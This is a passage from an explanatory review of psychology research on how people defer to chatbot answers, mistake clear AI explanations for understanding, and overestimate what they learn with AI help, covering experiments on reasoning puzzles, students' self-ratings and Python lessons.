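| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

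People offered money and given feedback rejected 42% of wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback, because the same people got both.

But Shaw and Nave's conclusion that this treatment reduced surrender needs a qualification, because money and feedback improved people's accuracy even more when they worked alone than when the chatbot was wrong. In the control group, accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower with a wrong chatbot than without one, and in the motivated group it was about 19 points lower. The comparison is rough, as it rests on one unaided problem per person. Still, motivated people did better alone, and their accuracy fell substantially when the chatbot was wrong.

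#### Who resisted?

People who trusted AI less were better at rejecting its mistakes across all the pooled data, and this was the most consistent difference between individuals. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, also resisted the mistakes more, as did people who scored well on a two-minute reasoning test. Neither measure predicted who followed the chatbot when Study 2 was analyzed alone.

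In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and its mistakes had no clear effect on them. They trusted AI less than regular users did and scored higher on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, but they did no better on the reasoning test. Because they chose whether to consult the chatbot, this result doesn't show that other people would do as well by avoiding it.

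### Checking at work and in class

In both sets of experiments, the researchers randomly decided who had AI or when it was right, so the results are evidence about cause. But few people have a reason to check a puzzle in an online survey. People at work often have a reason to check, and their reports are more encouraging, though they are weaker evidence.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week for real examples of how they used it. In 59% of the 936 examples, people said they had thought critically. One person ran the code a chatbot had written and watched how it behaved. A teacher who had generated a picture about hand washing noticed that it had no soap dispensers and asked for a new one. A job seeker checked the websites of the companies a chatbot had listed and found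 that they had no such role.

When people described how they did this, 114 mentioned comparing the AI's output with outside sources, and 23 mentioned checking the sources it cited. These figures count people who mentioned checking, so they don't show how often anyone checks. The survey also began by explaining critical thinking with examples, such as verifying the accuracy of code. This helped participants understand the question but may have made them more likely to say yes.

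In Lee and colleagues' survey, people who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. This fits Shaw and Nave's finding on trust, but it is a correlation between the same people's answers in a single survey. Lee and colleagues controlled for the type of task, but they used only three broad categories. Within each category, easier tasks could have both made people more confident in the AI and required less thought.

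Lee and colleagues also point out that a person who uses AI text unchanged may have decided, after careful thought, that it needed no changes. The finished document doesn't show that decision, and the same problem applies to the experiments. People also accept correct but mediocre answers that a little thought would have improved. Counting only errors would not detect this.

#### Do regular users reflect less?

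A person might accept a chatbot's answer to one problem unchecked without becoming less reflective in general. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) looked for a lasting habit by surveying 299 STEM students at five North American universities. They asked how much the students trusted and used generative AI in their courses and how they usually studied.

Students who used AI more reported less reflection (standardised coefficient −0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand why things work (−0.21). A student whose use was one standard deviation above average would thus tend to score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection. Neither more experience with AI nor more years at university weakened these links. Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, and so tended to report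 less reflection.

Choudhuri and colleagues describe AI use as "affecting" these habits and suggest a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate their thinking get worse at it and so delegate more. But they acknowledge that a survey done at one time shows associations, not causes. A student who never liked puzzling over things has good reason to use a chatbot more, and would have reported little reflection even before chatbots existed. To tell whether AI use reduces reflection or less reflective students use AI more, researchers would have to follow the same students for a year or more and see which change comes first.

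The paper also gives the third coefficient, for the need to understand, as −0.21 with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.34, so either the coefficient or the interval has the wrong sign. The paper's plots show the need to understand falling as AI use rises, which fits the negative coefficient. But the students rated their own habits, so those who use AI a lot may think less or may only believe they do. Testing whether students can find the flaw in an argument unaided would help settle which is true.

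#### Do pupils ask a second question?

In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) observed how pupils used AI instead of asking them about it. In an hour-long session, 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 worked on six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask, sometimes precise and sometimes vague. Pupils judged the suggestion, then used it or wrote their own question. They rated every reply and finally explained the answer in their own words.

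The pupils couldn't reliably tell good suggestions from bad ones. Even when they judged a suggestion to be bad, they used it 76% of the time. Only 14 of the 63 pupils asked any follow-up questions, 22 in total. On average, pupils explained about half of the six problems correctly, though ChatGPT could have helped with all of them if they had questioned it well.

The pupils also accepted weak replies almost as often as strong ones. According to Abdelghani and colleagues, they accepted 71.4% of the replies that the researchers had marked as low-level and 75.9% of those marked as high-level. Two details make this less damning. "Low-level" meant vague, isolated or circular, so a low-level reply could still be true. The researchers also counted a rating of 2 or 3 out of 3 as acceptance, but a 2 meant that the reply gave general or incomplete information and did not fully help, so a pupil who gave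 a vague reply a 2 had described it accurately.

The lack of follow-up questions is the stronger result, because it doesn't depend on how anyone scored the ratings. But the study had no group working without AI, and pupils with a textbook might also have stopped at the first paragraph that seemed relevant. The pupils in the study also had only about ten minutes for each problem, including the ratings, which left little time for follow-up questions.

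Pupils who thought more highly of AI were worse at judging its replies, and so were those who said they already knew the subject. Pupils who saw AI as less fair and as taking more effort to use asked more follow-up questions. The study had only 63 pupils, so these correlations are uncertain. They agree with Shaw and Nave's results on trust, but they do not suggest that people check more carefully on subjects they think they know.

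### Is it irrational to defer to a system that is usually right?

People learn most of what they know from others. A patient who stops saying "I don't know" about a rash after a good doctor diagnoses it has not judged badly. If chatbots are usually right, the same could be true of someone who accepts their answers. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the AI is better at the task.

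Their own figures support this. If the chatbot is right with probability p, and people use it as they did in Study 1, their accuracy will be

31.5% + p × (71.0% − 31.5%)

People with access to the chatbot would solve more problems than people working alone, who solved 45.8%, if the chatbot were right more than about 36% of the time. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half of the time, so people with access to it solved roughly 51% of the problems. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would have raised this to about 69%. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better chatbot the same way, which is probably too pessimistic because they would have reason to consult it more often.

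Most of the overconfidence in Study 1 was present without the chatbot. People with AI were about 26 points more confident than their accuracy justified, while people without AI were about 20 points too confident.

Marcoccia and colleagues designed their film questions to rule out sensible delegation, and reason that people can't have been deferring to a reliable tool because the tool was unreliable. But the participants had no way of knowing that. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and they had to judge the AI by what they knew of other chatbots. When the researchers put the same six questions to three newer chatbots in July 2026, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but often got the others right, and all three correctly answered that Asenath in *Joseph: King of Dreams* has a cat. So it was reasonable for a participant to expect a chatbot to get this right, and those who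 did were misled because the researchers had chosen a weaker model. The experiments show that deference can do harm, but not that the people who deferred were foolish.

One limit of this defence is that people didn't adjust much to the evidence in front of them. A puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test takes a minute or two to check, yet people in Study 1 who asked the chatbot followed it 80% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 93% when it was right. In Study 3, people learned after every answer whether they had been correct and were losing money by trusting the chatbot's mistakes, but they still accepted more than half of those mistakes. Seven problems may be too few to learn from, but a sensible person who has just caught an adviser in several errors would usually start checking.

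How much checking makes sense depends on the stakes. A check that reliably catches mistakes is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of the check. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and an error would cost $100, a check is worth up to $5. For a question about a cartoon turtle with nothing at stake, no check is worth making, and guessing carries no penalty. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants without payments were in this position, much like a language model taking a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". The studies with payments are better evidence about judgment because caution had some value there, and people with AI still showed little of it.

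This calculation also requires knowing how often the chatbot is right on questions of that kind, which a person can learn only by checking some of its answers or relying on someone who has. Patients can trust a doctor partly because examiners and colleagues have checked the doctor's work. A person who accepts everything a chatbot writes will notice only the errors that cause trouble, and may assume that the other answers were accurate. Lee and colleagues found that people who are confident in AI think less critically, but those people may have good reason to trust it or may never have tested it. The survey can't show which, because it didn't record whether the AI's work was correct.

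The argument from accuracy also assumes that people only want the right answer. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may be responding rationally to courses that reward finished work and rarely penalise shallow understanding. The student with the broken program might need another twenty minutes to find out why the loop stopped one mark early, and would earn no extra marks for it this week. If the student only wants the marks, it is rational to stop when the program prints 70.

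## Why can a clear explanation feel like understanding?

A student who wants to know why the loop missed a mark, not just fix the program, also has to decide when to stop inquiring. He will probably stop when he feels that he understands. If that feeling comes too early, he will stop too early, even if the chatbot was right and he was willing to tolerate doubt. Singh and colleagues suspect that AI answers cause this feeling too early.

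Understanding something is different from feeling that you understand it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a work of philosophy, argues that people often have one without the other, and that this may be true of scientists too. If the student understands the loop, he can do things such as predict what the program would print if the list had a fourth mark. His feeling of understanding is his own estimate of whether he could do this. Psychologists had studied how people make such estimates, and how the estimates go wrong, for decades before chatbots existed.

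### What people go by

People can't inspect their memory to see whether a complete explanation is there. Unless they try to produce it, they have to guess from indirect cues. The student who has just read a paragraph about loops may notice that it was easy to read, that he knew all the words and that no question occurred to him.

People generally find it easier to read about things they know well, so ease is often a fair sign of knowledge. But a paragraph can also be easy to read because the writer was skilful or because it leaves out the difficult part, and neither shows that the student understands the subject. Having no questions is just as ambiguous, because a reader needs some understanding to notice what is missing.

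Knowing how to use something is another misleading cue. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Everyday language encourages this. Someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. When a researcher later asks how well they understand Bluetooth, they may unknowingly rate how well they can use it. As the paper's title says, people rate their understanding lower when the question is explicitly about the mechanism.

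*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar mistake about natural phenomena. People assume that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand what causes it. Someone who has watched the Moon wax and wane all their life may feel that they know why it does so, yet wrongly attribute its phases to the Earth's shadow.

### Measuring the illusion of explanatory depth

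The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one can explain something better than one can, which lasts until one tries. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002 and devised a way to measure it, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out in steps:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like.
2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
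3. They write a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, with a causal chain that connects the steps.
4. They answer a question that only someone who understands the mechanism could get right, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again on the same scale.

The size of the illusion is the drop between the first rating and the last. Someone might give zippers a 5 because they have used them for decades, then write only that the slider pulls the two rows of teeth together. This describes what a zipper does without explaining how. To explain it fully, they would need to add that each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other, and that the slider brings the rows together at an angle so that each bump drops into the hollow opposite. After failing to write this, the person gives zippers a 3, a drop of two points.

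Rozenblit and Keil found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood something after trying to explain how it works. People overrated themselves much less on facts such as national capitals, the plots of films and procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence. One likely reason is that people can quickly check whether they know a capital by trying to recall it, but to check whether they understand a mechanism they have to work through it, which they seldom have reason to do. The illusion was also strongest for things with visible parts. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out much of how it works on the spot, and may mistake what they can see for what they remember. A chatbot's answer could mislead in the same way while it is still on the screen.

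The drop in people's self-ratings shows that they had overrated their understanding only if the second rating was more accurate. Rozenblit and Keil had some grounds for assuming it was, because participants had by then been given a test question and an expert's explanation. But the second rating may also reflect a general loss of confidence. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, then said they knew less about something unrelated, such as how snow forms. Writing about zippers can't have exposed a specific gap in their knowledge of snow. Some of the drop in the original procedure may therefore come from people discovering that explaining things is hard, rather than discovering what they don't know about the item.

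### Fluent lecturers and difficult classes

The illusion of explanatory depth concerns knowledge people have picked up over a lifetime. Research on teaching comes closer to showing whether a single clear explanation has the same effect.

In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed people one of two short videos of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly from notes. People who saw the fluent version expected to remember more than those who saw the other, but the two groups learned about the same amount.

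In a second experiment, people could study a written script after the video. Fluency changed how they rated the instructor, but those who had watched the fluent instructor did not study for significantly less time. This result gets less attention than the first, but it matters more for reflection, because the worry about AI is that a feeling of understanding makes people stop thinking.

Effort can also mislead people, by making them underestimate how much they have learned. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students in university physics classes to either a polished lecture or a session of group problem-solving on the same material. The students who worked on problems learned more but felt they had learned less. The researchers attributed this partly to the extra mental effort, which students seem to have taken as a sign that they were learning poorly. A student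 who spends twenty minutes hunting for the missing mark could make the same mistake and conclude that he would have learned more from the chatbot.

Two later studies of active classes had different results. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. That matches Deslauriers's result, but it is a correlation. The lower rating is also a misjudgment only if students in the active classes had learned at least as much.

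*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found the reverse in a randomised trial in which every student experienced both formats. The medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions, on both days of teaching and on all four questions about it. The paper suggests that these students, who had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, may have been better at judging their own learning. If that is right, beginners are the most easily misled by ease, and they are also the group in which Singh and colleagues expect the most harm. Another possibility is that the students just enjoyed the active sessions more. Only one of the four questions asked directly about learning. The others asked whether students enjoyed the session, how effective the instructor was and whether all courses should be taught that way, so students who had a better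 time would have scored higher on the "feeling of learning".

### Does searching the web make people feel knowledgeable?

Ease could give people a false feeling of understanding, and so could losing track of which knowledge is theirs and which belongs to the tool they are using.

The best-known evidence comes from nine experiments that Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published in 2015. Some participants searched the web for explanations of things like zippers, while others had no web access. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as why Atlantic hurricanes are more common in August. The searchers rated themselves higher, even when their searches hadn't turned up a full answer.

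The choice of unrelated subjects was useful because a well-written page about zippers could make someone overconfident about zippers, but it wouldn't make hurricanes easier to think about. Something about searching itself seems to have raised people's opinion of what they knew. Fisher and colleagues proposed that people mistake having access to information for having it in their heads.

Participants may not have understood the question as intended. Someone who has just been using Google might take "how well could you explain this?" to mean "with the web to hand", in which case a high rating would be accurate. Fisher and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing people brain scans and asking which one looked like their own brain answering the questions. Searchers picked scans with more activity. But few people know what their brain would look like on a scan, and someone who felt generally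 capable after a run of searches might pick a more active scan for that reason alone.

At least one other laboratory has found the same basic effect. Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh reported in 2023 that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. The evidence about habitual searching is less conclusive. *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis of research up to June 2023, links frequent searching with higher cognitive self-esteem (how well people think of their own memory and thinking), but its results varied by region. The link may also exist because people who think well of their own abilities search more.

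Even without a device, people can feel they understand something because somebody else does, though a stranger's understanding shouldn't affect their own. Psychologists call this the community of knowledge effect. *You Understand, So I Understand* examined it by having people read about a scientific finding. They rated their own understanding at 3.11 on average when told that scientists understood the finding, and at 2.70 when told that scientists didn't. Their rating of how well they could explain it was also higher in the first case, at 3.09 compared with 2.72.

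However, people were also more inclined to believe that the thing they had read about existed when scientists understood it (3.13 compared with 2.73), a difference of about the same size. So participants may have rated the well-understood findings more favourably in every respect, including how well they themselves understood them, without mistaking the scientists' understanding for their own.

### Two explanations and what each predicts

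The first explanation is that readers mistake ease for mastery, and the second is that they mistake the tool's knowledge for their own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on search engines and AI, favours the second and predicts that the illusion will grow as access becomes more seamless. It adds that people may also overestimate the source, either by trusting its authority or by taking a shallow explanation for a deep one. A reader who makes the latter mistake might fully understand the chatbot's answer and be wrong only in thinking it complete.

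The two explanations lead to different predictions. If ease causes the false confidence, a clear textbook should mislead people as much as a clear chatbot, and the confidence should be limited to the subject explained. If borrowed knowledge causes it, the confidence should depend on where the text came from and whether the reader can go back for more, and it may spread to subjects the reader never asked about. The lecturer experiment supports the first explanation, since nobody there had a tool to borrow from, and the hurricane questions support the second. Both could easily be true of the same person at the same time.

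They may also need different remedies. Plainer or rougher prose might help with the first but would do nothing about the second, and the failed font experiments give little reason to expect that making text harder to read would help much.

### The same text from a chatbot or on a page

The experiment most directly relevant to chatbots comes from the University of Chile. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) gave 102 university students four questions about everyday things. According to El Ciudadano's *Engaging with ChatGPT May Enhance Learning Illusions in University Students* (2026), the questions were why leap years exist, how glass is made, how zippers work and why the Moon has phases.

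The researchers had ChatGPT-4.5 write a detailed explanation for each question in advance, then randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned the prepared explanations. A second read the same explanations on a screen without being told where the text came from. The third got nothing to read.

All the students then rated how good an explanation they could give, on a seven-point scale. They wrote their explanations and rated those too. Two independent raters marked the explanations from 1 to 4.

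| Group | Drop in self-rating | Average mark (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot | Largest | 2.47 |
| Read the same text | 0.54 points smaller than the chatbot group's | 2.75 |
| No materials | 0.90 points smaller than the chatbot group's | 1.8 |

Both differences in the drop were statistically significant, but the difference between the chatbot and the plain text was only modestly significant (p = 0.03). That difference had a standard error of 0.25, so its true size could be anywhere from almost zero to about one point on the scale.

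The students who used the chatbot also wrote less, averaging 43.8 words compared with 59.6 for the readers, and used a less varied vocabulary. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports that the chatbot users' explanations were less accurate than the readers'. The readers' explanations were closer to the original text, which could mean they understood more of it or remembered more of the wording.

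The chatbot group still learned something. Its explanations scored 0.67 points higher than those of students with no materials, about 70% of the readers' 0.95-point gain. This is one reason to be careful with headlines about false knowledge. *Estudiar usando ChatGPT genera una falsa sensación de conocimiento*, an article in the Argentine newspaper El Día, has such a headline but notes that the study does not conclude that using ChatGPT harms learning.

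#### What holding the text constant shows

In most comparisons between AI and other sources, the groups may have differed because they read different text. In the Chilean experiment, the chatbot and the page gave the same facts in the same words, so accuracy, length, style and fluency can't explain why the groups differed.

The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that a chatbot's smooth writing fully explains the inflated confidence. By subtraction, the readers' drop was about 0.36 points larger than the drop among students with no materials. If the gap is real, a clear text inflates confidence a little, and asking a chatbot for it inflates confidence further. But the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates and could be due to chance.

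The study's design doesn't establish that the students mistook the chatbot's knowledge for their own, as Fisher and colleagues' searchers seemed to do with the web's, because the two groups differed in several ways at once. The chatbot group typed questions and knew it was dealing with ChatGPT, while the other group read a text without knowing who had written it. Asking questions may make people feel they have worked for the answer, or it may just distract them. A customised chatbot in a laboratory is also more novel than a page of text.

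Reading time could matter most. People who receive a long reply in a chat window may skim it, as they do with chatbots at home, while people who receive a page from an experimenter may assume they should study it. Skimming would explain the shorter and weaker explanations even if no one mistook the chatbot's knowledge for their own. It would still be a drawback of using chatbots, but students could avoid it by reading more slowly.

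Researchers could separate some of these causes by comparing four groups. Two would ask for the text and two would receive it without asking. In each pair, one group would believe the text came from ChatGPT and the other that it came from a textbook. The comparison would show whether the supposed source matters and whether asking for the text does. Researchers could also record how long each person spent on the text to check for skimming.

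#### Did the chatbot make students more confident?

A large drop can come from a high first rating or a low second one. Suppose both groups first rated themselves 5, and then the readers rated their written explanations 4 while the chatbot users rated theirs 3.5. The chatbot users' drop would be half a point larger, which is about what Aslanov and Felmer found, even though the chatbot had not made them more confident to begin with. They would have been overconfident only in the sense that they had learned less than the readers and hadn't noticed.

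The two ratings in the Chilean experiment also measured different things. In Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, people rate their understanding both times. The Chilean students first rated the explanation they could give, and later the one they had written. A student who could have written 60 words about glass but only bothered to write 40 would rightly give the result a lower rating. He would show a large drop without ever having been wrong about his understanding.

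This objection matters because the chatbot group wrote much less. Melumad and Yun's participants also wrote shorter advice after learning from AI summaries. Getting an answer from a chatbot may make people put less effort into what they do with it next. The independent marks can't show whether people understood less or just tried less, since a lazy explanation scores badly too. A short test with specific questions, like the one in Rozenblit and Keil's fourth step, would depend less on how much people felt like writing.

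Ernesto Guerra, who also worked on the study, gave El Ciudadano a simpler interpretation, that a person may follow an explanation as it is presented but be unable to reconstruct it afterwards. While people read, each sentence prompts the next thought, and they lose those prompts when they have to write the explanation on an empty page.

### Results that point the other way

The Chilean experiment involved 102 students, four questions and one prepared reply to each question, so it needs repeating before anyone relies much on its results. Not all other experiments have found the same thing.

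Klopukh's master's thesis at the University of Maryland, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, compared three ways of reviewing a text: rereading it, reading a study guide written by ChatGPT, and filling in blanks in an interactive version of that guide. Participants who used the interactive guide predicted their overall performance more accurately and with less overconfidence than either other group. They were also better at telling which passages they knew well and which they didn't. They did better on test questions that matched the blanks, but the AI materials in general did not raise scores above those from rereading.

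The more interactive format went with a larger illusion in the Chilean study but a smaller one in the Maryland study. The two formats were interactive in very different ways. The Chilean students asked a question and received a finished answer, which didn't show them what they could produce themselves. The Maryland participants had to supply missing words, and someone who can't fill in a blank is unlikely to think they know the answer. Filling in blanks works like a small version of the written explanation in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure.

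Melumad and Yun's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people mistake ease for learning, because their summary readers felt they had learned less than people who followed links. The two findings are compatible if people judge how much they learned differently from how well they could explain it. To judge how much they learned, they may think back over what they did, and someone who spent two minutes on a summary knows that it wasn't much. But they haven't yet tried to explain the topic, so they may judge that ability from cues such as how clear the text seemed. Nobody has tested this by asking the same people both questions after the same AI answer.

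## Do learners overestimate what they learned from AI?

After an hour with a chatbot, a student can ask himself how well he did, how much he learned, or how well he would do without it. The right answers can be very different, though people tend to confuse these questions. Singh and colleagues claim that learners frequently overestimate how much they learn from AI. The most widely reported experiment on AI and overconfidence is about the first question, how well people did while they still had the chatbot.

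### Three judgments about one lesson

Suppose the student with the broken program then takes a lesson with eight exercises on loops. Before the lesson, he could have solved two of them. With a chatbot's help, he solves seven. A week later, he solves three of eight similar exercises on a test he takes alone.

A student can judge his work with AI accurately and still badly misjudge what he learned from it. If he does well in a lesson with AI but then solves three exercises on a test, only one more than he could solve before, he is right to say that the lesson went well but wrong to say that he learned a lot. If he predicted before the test that he would solve six, he overestimated his result by three.

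In a conceptual review, *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, Maier (2026) argues that people may take the result of AI-assisted work as a sign of their own competence. The student handed in seven correct exercises, but he produced them with the chatbot, and nothing on the screen shows him how much of the work was his. A student working alone gets a more accurate signal, because he has to stop when he doesn't know what to do next.

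Students' homework scores can rise with AI while their exam scores fall. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. They estimate that adopting AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut the time spent on homework by 30%, but lowered scores in monthly closed-book exams by 20% within six months. The researchers compared students who adopted AI at different times, which gives weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment. If the estimates are right, a student who judged his progress by his homework would have thought he was improving while his exam results got worse.

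### Bias and sensitivity

People can be wrong about their own performance in two ways. They can expect too high or too low a score overall, which researchers call bias. They can also fail to tell which of their answers are right. Sensitivity measures this ability by how much more confident people are in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

To calculate bias, subtract the actual score from the estimate. Someone who expects 8 out of 10 and gets 5 has a bias of +3. Sensitivity requires more data, because people have to say how sure they are of each answer. Suppose three students take a ten-question quiz on loops, and each gets five questions right:

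| Student | Confidence in the 5 right answers | Confidence in the 5 wrong answers | Average confidence | Bias | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 80% | 80% | +30 points | 0 |
| Ben | 95% | 65% | 80% | +30 points | 30 points |
| Carla | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Anna and Ben are equally overconfident, but Ben, unlike Anna, could find his mistakes by rechecking the answers he is least sure of. Carla is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall, but she can't tell which half of her answers is wrong.

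Bias and sensitivity both matter for reflection. A student with a large positive bias will probably stop studying too soon, while one with no sensitivity may keep studying but spend the time on the wrong things. A teacher could reduce Anna's bias by warning her that students usually score 30 points lower than they expect, but the warning wouldn't help her find the lines of code she has misunderstood.

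Steyvers and colleagues measured something similar by asking people which of a chatbot's answers were correct. Studies of learning instead ask people to judge their own answers, and most have measured only bias or something less precise.

### How well did I do with the AI?

Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues, a team led from Aalto University in Finland, published a widely reported experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* under the title *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the first of their two studies, according to Renstrom (2026), people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools.

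The two studies had 246 and 452 participants, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment. In the first, people who used AI scored about three points above a normative baseline but overestimated their scores by about four points, or about 20 percentage points on a 20-question test.

The estimated and actual scores are both for a test that people took with a chatbot's help, so they don't show whether anyone got better at logic or thought they had. They are still relevant to reflection, because a person who thinks the work is nearly perfect has little reason to look at it again. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* adds that most participants relied on single prompts and didn't question the answers.

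#### Would they have overestimated anyway?

Unless people working alone are less biased, a four-point bias is not evidence that AI causes overconfidence. The difference may be small. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, most of the overconfidence was present without a chatbot, and much of the error on the law-school questions could also have occurred without one.

To find out how much AI use contributes to overestimation, researchers would need a comparison group who answered the same questions alone and then estimated their own scores. Accounts of the study's comparison differ. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* says that AI users outscored people working alone, while Koch refers to a normative baseline, meaning the scores people usually get. Such a baseline can show that performance rose, but not that self-assessment got worse, unless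 the people behind it also estimated their scores.

The size of the bias also depends on how good the chatbot is. Someone who copies every answer might guess that he got 16 out of 20, because he thinks chatbots usually get such questions right. He has overestimated his score by four points if the chatbot got 12 right, but underestimated it by three if he used a better chatbot that got 19 right, even though he knows no more about logic or himself. So four points is a poor guide to how overconfident people are with current models.

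#### Why might knowing about AI make it worse?

Neuroscience News reports that people with more AI literacy overestimated their scores more than novices did. People who understand how a language model works should know that it makes mistakes, but they also know how capable it is, and may expect it to do better on a law-school exam than it did. In that case, they would be misjudging the chatbot at least as much as themselves.

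General self-confidence could also produce the link. If researchers measure AI literacy by asking people how much they know, self-confident people will tend to report both more knowledge of AI and a higher test score. Whichever explanation is right, the result gives reason to doubt that teaching people about AI will by itself make them better judges of AI-assisted work. Similarly, Abdelghani and colleagues found that the French pupils in their study who thought more highly of AI were worse at judging its replies.

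### Why "Dunning-Kruger effect" fits poorly

Many people describe overconfidence with AI as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that people who did badly on tests of logic, grammar and humour greatly overestimated how they compared with others, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. They argued that people need much the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so someone who can't follow an argument also can't tell that they haven't understood it.

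The Dunning-Kruger effect is a difference in overconfidence between weak and strong performers, not overconfidence in general. If AI strengthened the effect, the weakest performers would become even more overconfident relative to the strongest. Fernandes and colleagues found that the difference shrank or disappeared. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people who used ChatGPT overestimated themselves "across the board".

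The "reverse" Dunning-Kruger effect in the headlines refers to a different finding, that people with high AI literacy were more overconfident. But Kruger and Dunning sorted people by their test scores, and a person can know a lot about AI while being bad at logic.

The missing difference is also hard to interpret. Suppose everyone guesses 15 out of 20, whatever their ability. If the weakest person working alone scores 7 and the strongest 17, the weakest has overestimated by eight points and the strongest has underestimated by two. This looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though both made the same guess. Now suppose AI brings everyone's score to between 12 and 14. Everyone then overestimates by one to three points, and the pattern has almost gone, but nobody has become better or worse at judging their own work. Koch notes that psychologists still debate how to interpret and measure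 the original effect.

Koch proposes the term "metacognitive decoupling" instead. Without AI, the quality of a person's work is usually a fair guide to how well they understand the subject. With AI, the work can improve a great deal while understanding improves little, so people who judge themselves by the work will overestimate their abilities. This fits the results better than a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect does, but Koch concedes that the idea is assembled from experiments that each cover only part of it. It also allows people to become overconfident, underconfident or both by turns, depending on how they form their confidence, so it will be hard to refute until someone specifies when to expect each outcome.

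In one of those experiments, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied 249 people and found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. The usual story about overconfidence with AI is the opposite, that people paste in whatever the chatbot gives them. One doctor might ignore a correct AI warning because he is overconfident in his own diagnosis, while another might accept a false warning because he trusts the AI. The label matters in practice because telling both doctors to be less confident in themselves would help only the first.

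### How much did I learn?

For their claim about learning, Singh and colleagues rely on *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024). It includes two laboratory experiments at a German university, where students with little or no experience of Python programming tried to learn the basics.

Each student took a 20-question test, worked for 45 minutes through 24 short lessons that each ended with an exercise, and then took another 20-question test on the same topics. Randomly chosen students had ChatGPT in a window beside the lessons, but not during either test. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and could solve every exercise. Students received €10 plus €1 for each question they solved on the final test, so they had a reason to learn.

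The laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, which the researchers had not intended. They suspected that this had kept students from using the chatbot much, so three weeks later they ran a second experiment with copying and pasting enabled.

| Experiment | People analysed | Exercises solved: without vs with chatbot | Gain between tests: without vs with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no copying and pasting | 107 | 15.1 vs 16.3 | 4.8 vs 5.4 questions |
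| Second, with copying and pasting | 69 | 14.3 vs 18.0 | 4.2 vs 5.0 questions |

The chatbot did not significantly change how much students learned in either experiment. In the second, it clearly helped them during the lessons, where they solved nearly four more exercises than students without it, but they gained less than one extra question on the test.

After the final test, students rated their learning progress on a five-point scale. Lehmann and colleagues pooled the two experiments, which gave them 176 students, and compared people whose scores had risen by the same amount. Those who had had the chatbot rated their progress 0.34 points higher (p = 0.044). Each additional question gained went with a rating 0.154 points higher, so having the chatbot raised the rating by as much as

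0.338 / 0.154 ≈ 2.2 questions

The average student gained about five. Students with the chatbot therefore described their progress roughly as other students would have described a gain of seven.

#### How much weight can this bear?

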